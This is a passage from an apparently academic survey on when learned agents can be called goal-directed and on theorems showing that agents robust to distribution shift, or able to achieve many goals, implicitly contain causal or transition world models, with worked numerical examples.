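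For an agent that acts over many steps, the word makes a stronger prediction. An agent whose goal is the corner of a maze should get there from new starting points and around new walls. Langosco and colleagues turn this into a test by comparing two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

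The first sum covers reward functions $R$ that the agent might be pursuing, and the second covers fixed rules $d$ for reacting to observations. Each $\eta$ is a prior probability. Behavior counts as goal-directed if the agent is more likely to be pursuing a reward function than following a fixed rule. In a simple grid world, the probability that the agent was pursuing a goal was 0.9999 when it took paths to the goal's old location, and 0.07 when it wandered at random until it met a memorized route.

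The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition of goal misgeneralization requires low reward in the new environment but does not specify how low.

Brown and Young provide better evidence that goals can be useful for prediction. They trained 108 agents to reach one object, or one object and then another, and tested them in mazes with 276 pairs of objects. For each agent, they gave every object a single score and predicted the agent's choices from the difference in scores, using the same formula as for reward models. For pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted 89.7% of the time which object the agent reached more often, even though nothing in the training had required the agents' choices to be this consistent.

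The scores also depended on the order of training. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, and already valuing one feature made it harder for the agent to learn to value a new one. Similarly, features that image classifiers learn early can hinder them from learning others later.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that such measures only show how well a chosen model fits a system. If a mouse heads for cheese, its goal could be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. The permeable wall in CoinRun settled one question of this kind, but an experiment can only distinguish between goals that researchers have thought to compare.

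Looking inside the network can provide further evidence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded a rough map from a language model moving through a grid, including the positions of the model and its target. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map, and the study concludes that researchers need to examine internals as well as behavior. Rajcic and Søgaard argue, however, that this approach also has trouble telling a narrower goal from a broader one.

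The word "goal" therefore seems justified as a summary of an agent's behavior when one ranking of outcomes predicts that behavior in many new situations. It fits the agents of Brown and Young well. It fits the maze agent studied by Mini and colleagues less well, because that agent's choice between cheese and corner depends on distance. The word so far adds nothing to the description of the model that searches the web when it sees a cue. The evidence shows only that the cue makes a search more likely, since no experiment has tested whether the model would work around an obstacle to search.

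## What robustness to shift implies about an agent's internal model

Invariance methods look for causal or otherwise stable features in the hope that a predictor built on them will be robust. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, instead start with an agent that is already robust and ask what it must have learned. They prove that if an agent does well under a large enough set of shifts, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data.

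The "good regulator theorem" of 1970 is a well-known precursor of this idea. Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem shows only that some optimal controller acts as a deterministic function of the system's state. A controller that always does the same thing can satisfy that condition, so the theorem does not support the common reading that any good controller must have a model of what it controls.

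### Regret, causal models and the assumed shifts

The causal model in the theorem is a causal Bayesian network. It consists of a graph, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and the probability of each variable $v_i$ given its direct causes $\mathrm{pa}_i$:

$$p(v_1, \dots, v_n) = \prod_i p(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

An intervention on one variable changes only that variable's factor. If rain wets the pavement, hosing the pavement changes how it gets wet but not the chance of rain.

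The agent makes a decision and receives a payoff $U$ that depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret under a shift $\sigma$ is how much expected payoff it loses compared with $\pi^*_\sigma$, the best policy for that shift:

$$\delta_\sigma = \mathbb{E}_\sigma[U \mid \pi^*_\sigma] - \mathbb{E}_\sigma[U \mid \pi_\sigma]$$

The shifts are mixtures of local interventions. A local intervention replaces the value $v$ of a variable with $f(v)$, where $f$ depends only on $v$. For example, it might set the variable to a constant, add a constant to it or turn every yes into a no. A mixture applies one of several local interventions, chosen at random with set probabilities. The agent must have low regret under every such mixture on every environment variable, including those it cannot observe, and also when some of its inputs are hidden. The shifts do not change the payoff function.

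The agent is told which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that has to detect the shift itself needs at least the same knowledge.

The result also assumes that the best policy depends on the distribution of the environment, since otherwise one fixed rule would be enough. It further assumes that the decision does not affect any environment variable that influences the payoff.

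Under these assumptions, an agent with zero regret reveals the whole graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect the payoff, either directly or by influencing the agent's decision. If the regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing. The result holds for "almost all" environments, with finely tuned exceptions such as one where a variable changes only the variance of the payoff and never its average. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to work out a low-regret policy for each shift.

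### Recovering probabilities from choices

Suppose an agent has to guess whether the pavement is dry or wet without seeing it, and earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The pavement is dry with probability 0.7 when there is no rain and 0.1 when there is. These numbers come from a worked example in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025). We also assume that it rains half the time.

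An observer knows the payoffs but none of these probabilities, and can announce any shift and see what the agent guesses. The first shift prevents rain with probability $q$ and otherwise wets the pavement with a hose. At $q = 1$ the agent should guess "dry", and at $q = 0$ it should guess "wet". In between, the pavement is dry with probability $0.7q$, so the best guess switches where $0.7q = 0.5$, at $q = 5/7$. The observer sees the guess switch there and divides 0.5 by 5/7 to recover the 0.7.

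Two more mixtures reveal the rest:

| With probability $q$ | Otherwise | The guess switches at | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent rain | Wet the pavement | 5/7 | Dry 70% of the time without rain |
| Cause rain | Dry the pavement | 5/9 | Wet 90% of the time with rain |
| Leave everything alone | Dry the pavement | 5/6 | Wet 60% of the time overall |

The pavement is wet 30% of the time when the observer prevents rain and 90% when the observer causes it, so rain affects the pavement. If $p$ is the chance of rain, then $0.9p + 0.3(1 - p) = 0.6$, which gives $p = 0.5$. The observer now has the complete causal model without having seen the weather or the pavement. The general proof repeats this procedure for each variable in turn, working backward from the payoff.

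An agent that tolerates some regret may not switch guesses exactly where their expected payoffs are equal. In the first mixture the payoffs differ by $|1.4q - 1|$, so an agent that tolerates a regret of 0.05 may switch anywhere between $q = 0.68$ and $q = 0.75$. The observer's estimate of the 0.7 could then be anything from 0.67 to 0.74. At a tolerance of 0.4 the agent may guess "wet" at every $q$, so the observer would see no switch.

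Richens and Everitt tested the recovery procedure on simulated policies in 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden binary variables, and measured how the procedure's errors depend on the regret bound. This test does not show that trained agents meet the theorem's condition.

### A stricter kind of robustness

The theorem's condition is much stricter than what invariance methods aim for. On the blurred animals from the section on dataset shift, an invariant predictor uses apparent shape alone and is right 80% of the time in every country. Predicting from the background was right 90% of the time in training. An agent that knows this, and learns that someone has swapped grass and sand in all the photographs, can reverse those predictions and be right just as often. The invariant predictor therefore has a regret of 10 percentage points both before and after the swap.

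So the theorem does not apply to a good invariant predictor. An agent that meets the theorem's condition must represent how the spurious feature relates to the label, and invariance methods are designed to discard that information.

Robustness to a few shifts implies much less about an agent's internal model. If the shapes are perfectly clear and only the background varies between countries, the shape rule is optimal in every country. An agent following it has zero regret, but its choices reveal nothing about the background. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts still requires some causal knowledge, but their theorem does not establish how much.

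The result also limits what training can achieve. A correlation between rain and wet pavement is consistent with two causal graphs, one where rain wets the pavement and one where wet pavement brings rain. Suppose an agent guesses the weather from the pavement, and someone hoses the pavement down. The agent should ignore the pavement if the first graph is right and keep relying on it if the second is. If the training data do not determine the direction, no algorithm can guarantee low regret under all such shifts. Unlabeled data from the shifted environment can help, because a change in how often it rains changes how often the pavement is wet only under the first graph.

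### When decisions affect the environment

The assumption that decisions do not affect the relevant variables fits classification, but it excludes most of the agents in the preceding sections, whose actions affect their later rewards. Richens and Everitt thought the assumption mainly simplified their proofs. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version of their result without the assumption and shows how to apply that version to sequential tasks with partial observations.

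For this extension, Ceriscioli and Mohan's workshop paper assumes that the probabilities of everything the decision directly affects are already known. In one of its examples, an agent controls a sprinkler. The agent knows the month, which affects the chance of rain, and it earns a reward for wet grass minus a penalty for using water. The algorithm can recover how likely rain is in each month, but it must be given how rain and the sprinkler wet the grass. This is a limitation for sequential agents, because the effects of an agent's own actions are a large part of what one would want to recover.

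*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) works in the other direction on sequential tasks, starting from a given causal model. It treats shifts as interventions on that model and plans while tracking both the likely state and the likely shift.

### Agents that achieve many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) addresses sequential tasks directly by replacing the many shifts with many goals in one fixed environment. The environment is a fully observed MDP with finitely many states and no rewards. Its transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other.

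A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state eventually or in the next step, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent follows a deterministic policy, and for every goal up to depth $n$ its chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. Here $\delta$ is a relative failure rate. The policy then determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P = P(s' \mid s, a)$, with

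$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1 - P)}{(n - 1)(1 - \delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.064 at depth 50 and 0.032 at depth 200. An agent that fails often can still reveal an accurate model if it handles deep enough goals. But for a rare transition with $P = 0.001$, the bound at depth 50 is about 0.007, seven times the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about such transitions.

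The proof again works by finding where the agent's choice switches. Suppose the corridor robot, whose moves succeed with probability 0.9, must make ten attempts to move right from cell 3. With its first action, it must commit to either "at most $r$ attempts will succeed" or "more than $r$ will". At $r = 8$, "more than 8" is the better choice, with a 74% chance of being correct. At $r = 9$, "at most 9" is better, with a 65% chance. By our calculation, a switch between these two values means the success probability lies between about 0.84 and 0.93. With 100 attempts, the range narrows to between 0.894 and 0.904.

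Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no such model. To get to cell 4 in the next step, the robot has to know that moving right is its best option, but not whether the move works 60% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind reveals nothing useful about the transition probabilities.

Experiments tested the recovery on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to any of them. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the greatest depth at which the agent's average regret stayed low.

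The sequel does not extend the causal theorem to sequential tasks, because success at many goals requires less causal knowledge than success under many shifts. Suppose each state records both rain and wet pavement. The transition function gives the chance of each combination at the next step. An agent needs nothing more to plan for any goal. But almost any such function is consistent both with rain causing wet pavement within a step and with wet pavement causing rain. An agent can therefore be perfect at every goal without knowing what to expect after someone hoses the pavement.

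Even the transition probabilities, which predict what follows an action, describe the action's effect only if nothing unmeasured influences both the action and the outcome (Kori and Russo, 2026, *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*). If a driver brakes on hearing a horn and the recordings leave out the sound, braking may predict danger without causing it.

### Random policies, average regret and hidden states

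Two 2026 papers relax the sequel's assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allows the agent to act randomly, provided that $\delta$ is below 1/2. This method needs the limit because an agent that picks between the two commitments by coin toss always achieves at least half the best success rate, and its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough, each offering a choice between only two sequences.

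Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the bound on every goal with a bound on the average. If the better of two commitments succeeds with probability $\frac{1}{2} + m$ and the other with probability $\frac{1}{2} - m$, an agent that picks the wrong one with probability $w$ has a relative regret of

$$w \cdot \frac{4m}{1 + 2m}$$

With success chances of 65% and 35%, an agent that picks the wrong commitment 20% of the time succeeds about 9% less often than one that always picks the better option. Low average regret therefore means the agent rarely chooses wrongly when one option is clearly better. For $n$ attempts and an average regret of $\bar\delta$, one version of Nayebi's bound on the average model error is about $1.73/\sqrt{n} + 1.5\,\bar\delta$, plus a term that shrinks like $1/n$. This helps explain why the recovery worked for agents that failed at some goals. But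 the regret term does not shrink as $n$ grows, whereas the error under the worst-case guarantee goes to zero.

The papers appear to disagree about hidden states. Cifuentes proves that the transition probabilities can be recovered when the agent observes the state only partially, even if all states look identical to it. Nayebi argues that low regret no longer guarantees this, because different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations. The results differ because the papers define goals differently. Cifuentes defines them by the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. After its first choice, the optimal policy in the proof moves at random until it has made all the attempts. Cifuentes calls the result "somewhat counterintuitive" and acknowledges that it might fail if slow success counted for less. If goals referred only to observations, an agent that could observe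 nothing useful would need no model of the hidden states.

Nayebi's tests do refer to observations, so his conclusion is weaker. The agent's memory must distinguish between histories that lead to clearly different predictions on the tests, but it need not keep distinctions that no test requires.

### What it means to contain a model

In all these results, "learned" means someone can reconstruct the model from the policy's choices. Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model. A table listing the best decision for every shift would qualify, even if no part of it looked like a graph. Richens and colleagues say their theorem does not show that an agent uses its model to plan.

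The model is encoded, in the sense used earlier for representations, because a network's activations determine its policy, but a linear classifier or other simple predictor might not be able to decode it. Reconstructing the model also requires knowledge that the agent does not supply. The observer in the rain example knew the payoffs and the list of variables, and could ask about any shift.

The recovered model can also leave out important facts. We can infer from the corridor robot's choices that 90% of its moves succeed, but not whether a slip that stopped it from moving right would also have stopped it from moving left at the same moment. Nayebi proves that even someone who knew the transition probabilities perfectly could not, in general, answer such counterfactual questions.

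An agent with an accurate model may still plan badly and so have high regret, in which case the theorems guarantee nothing about its model. Richens and colleagues note that examining the agent's activations might then reveal knowledge that its choices do not.
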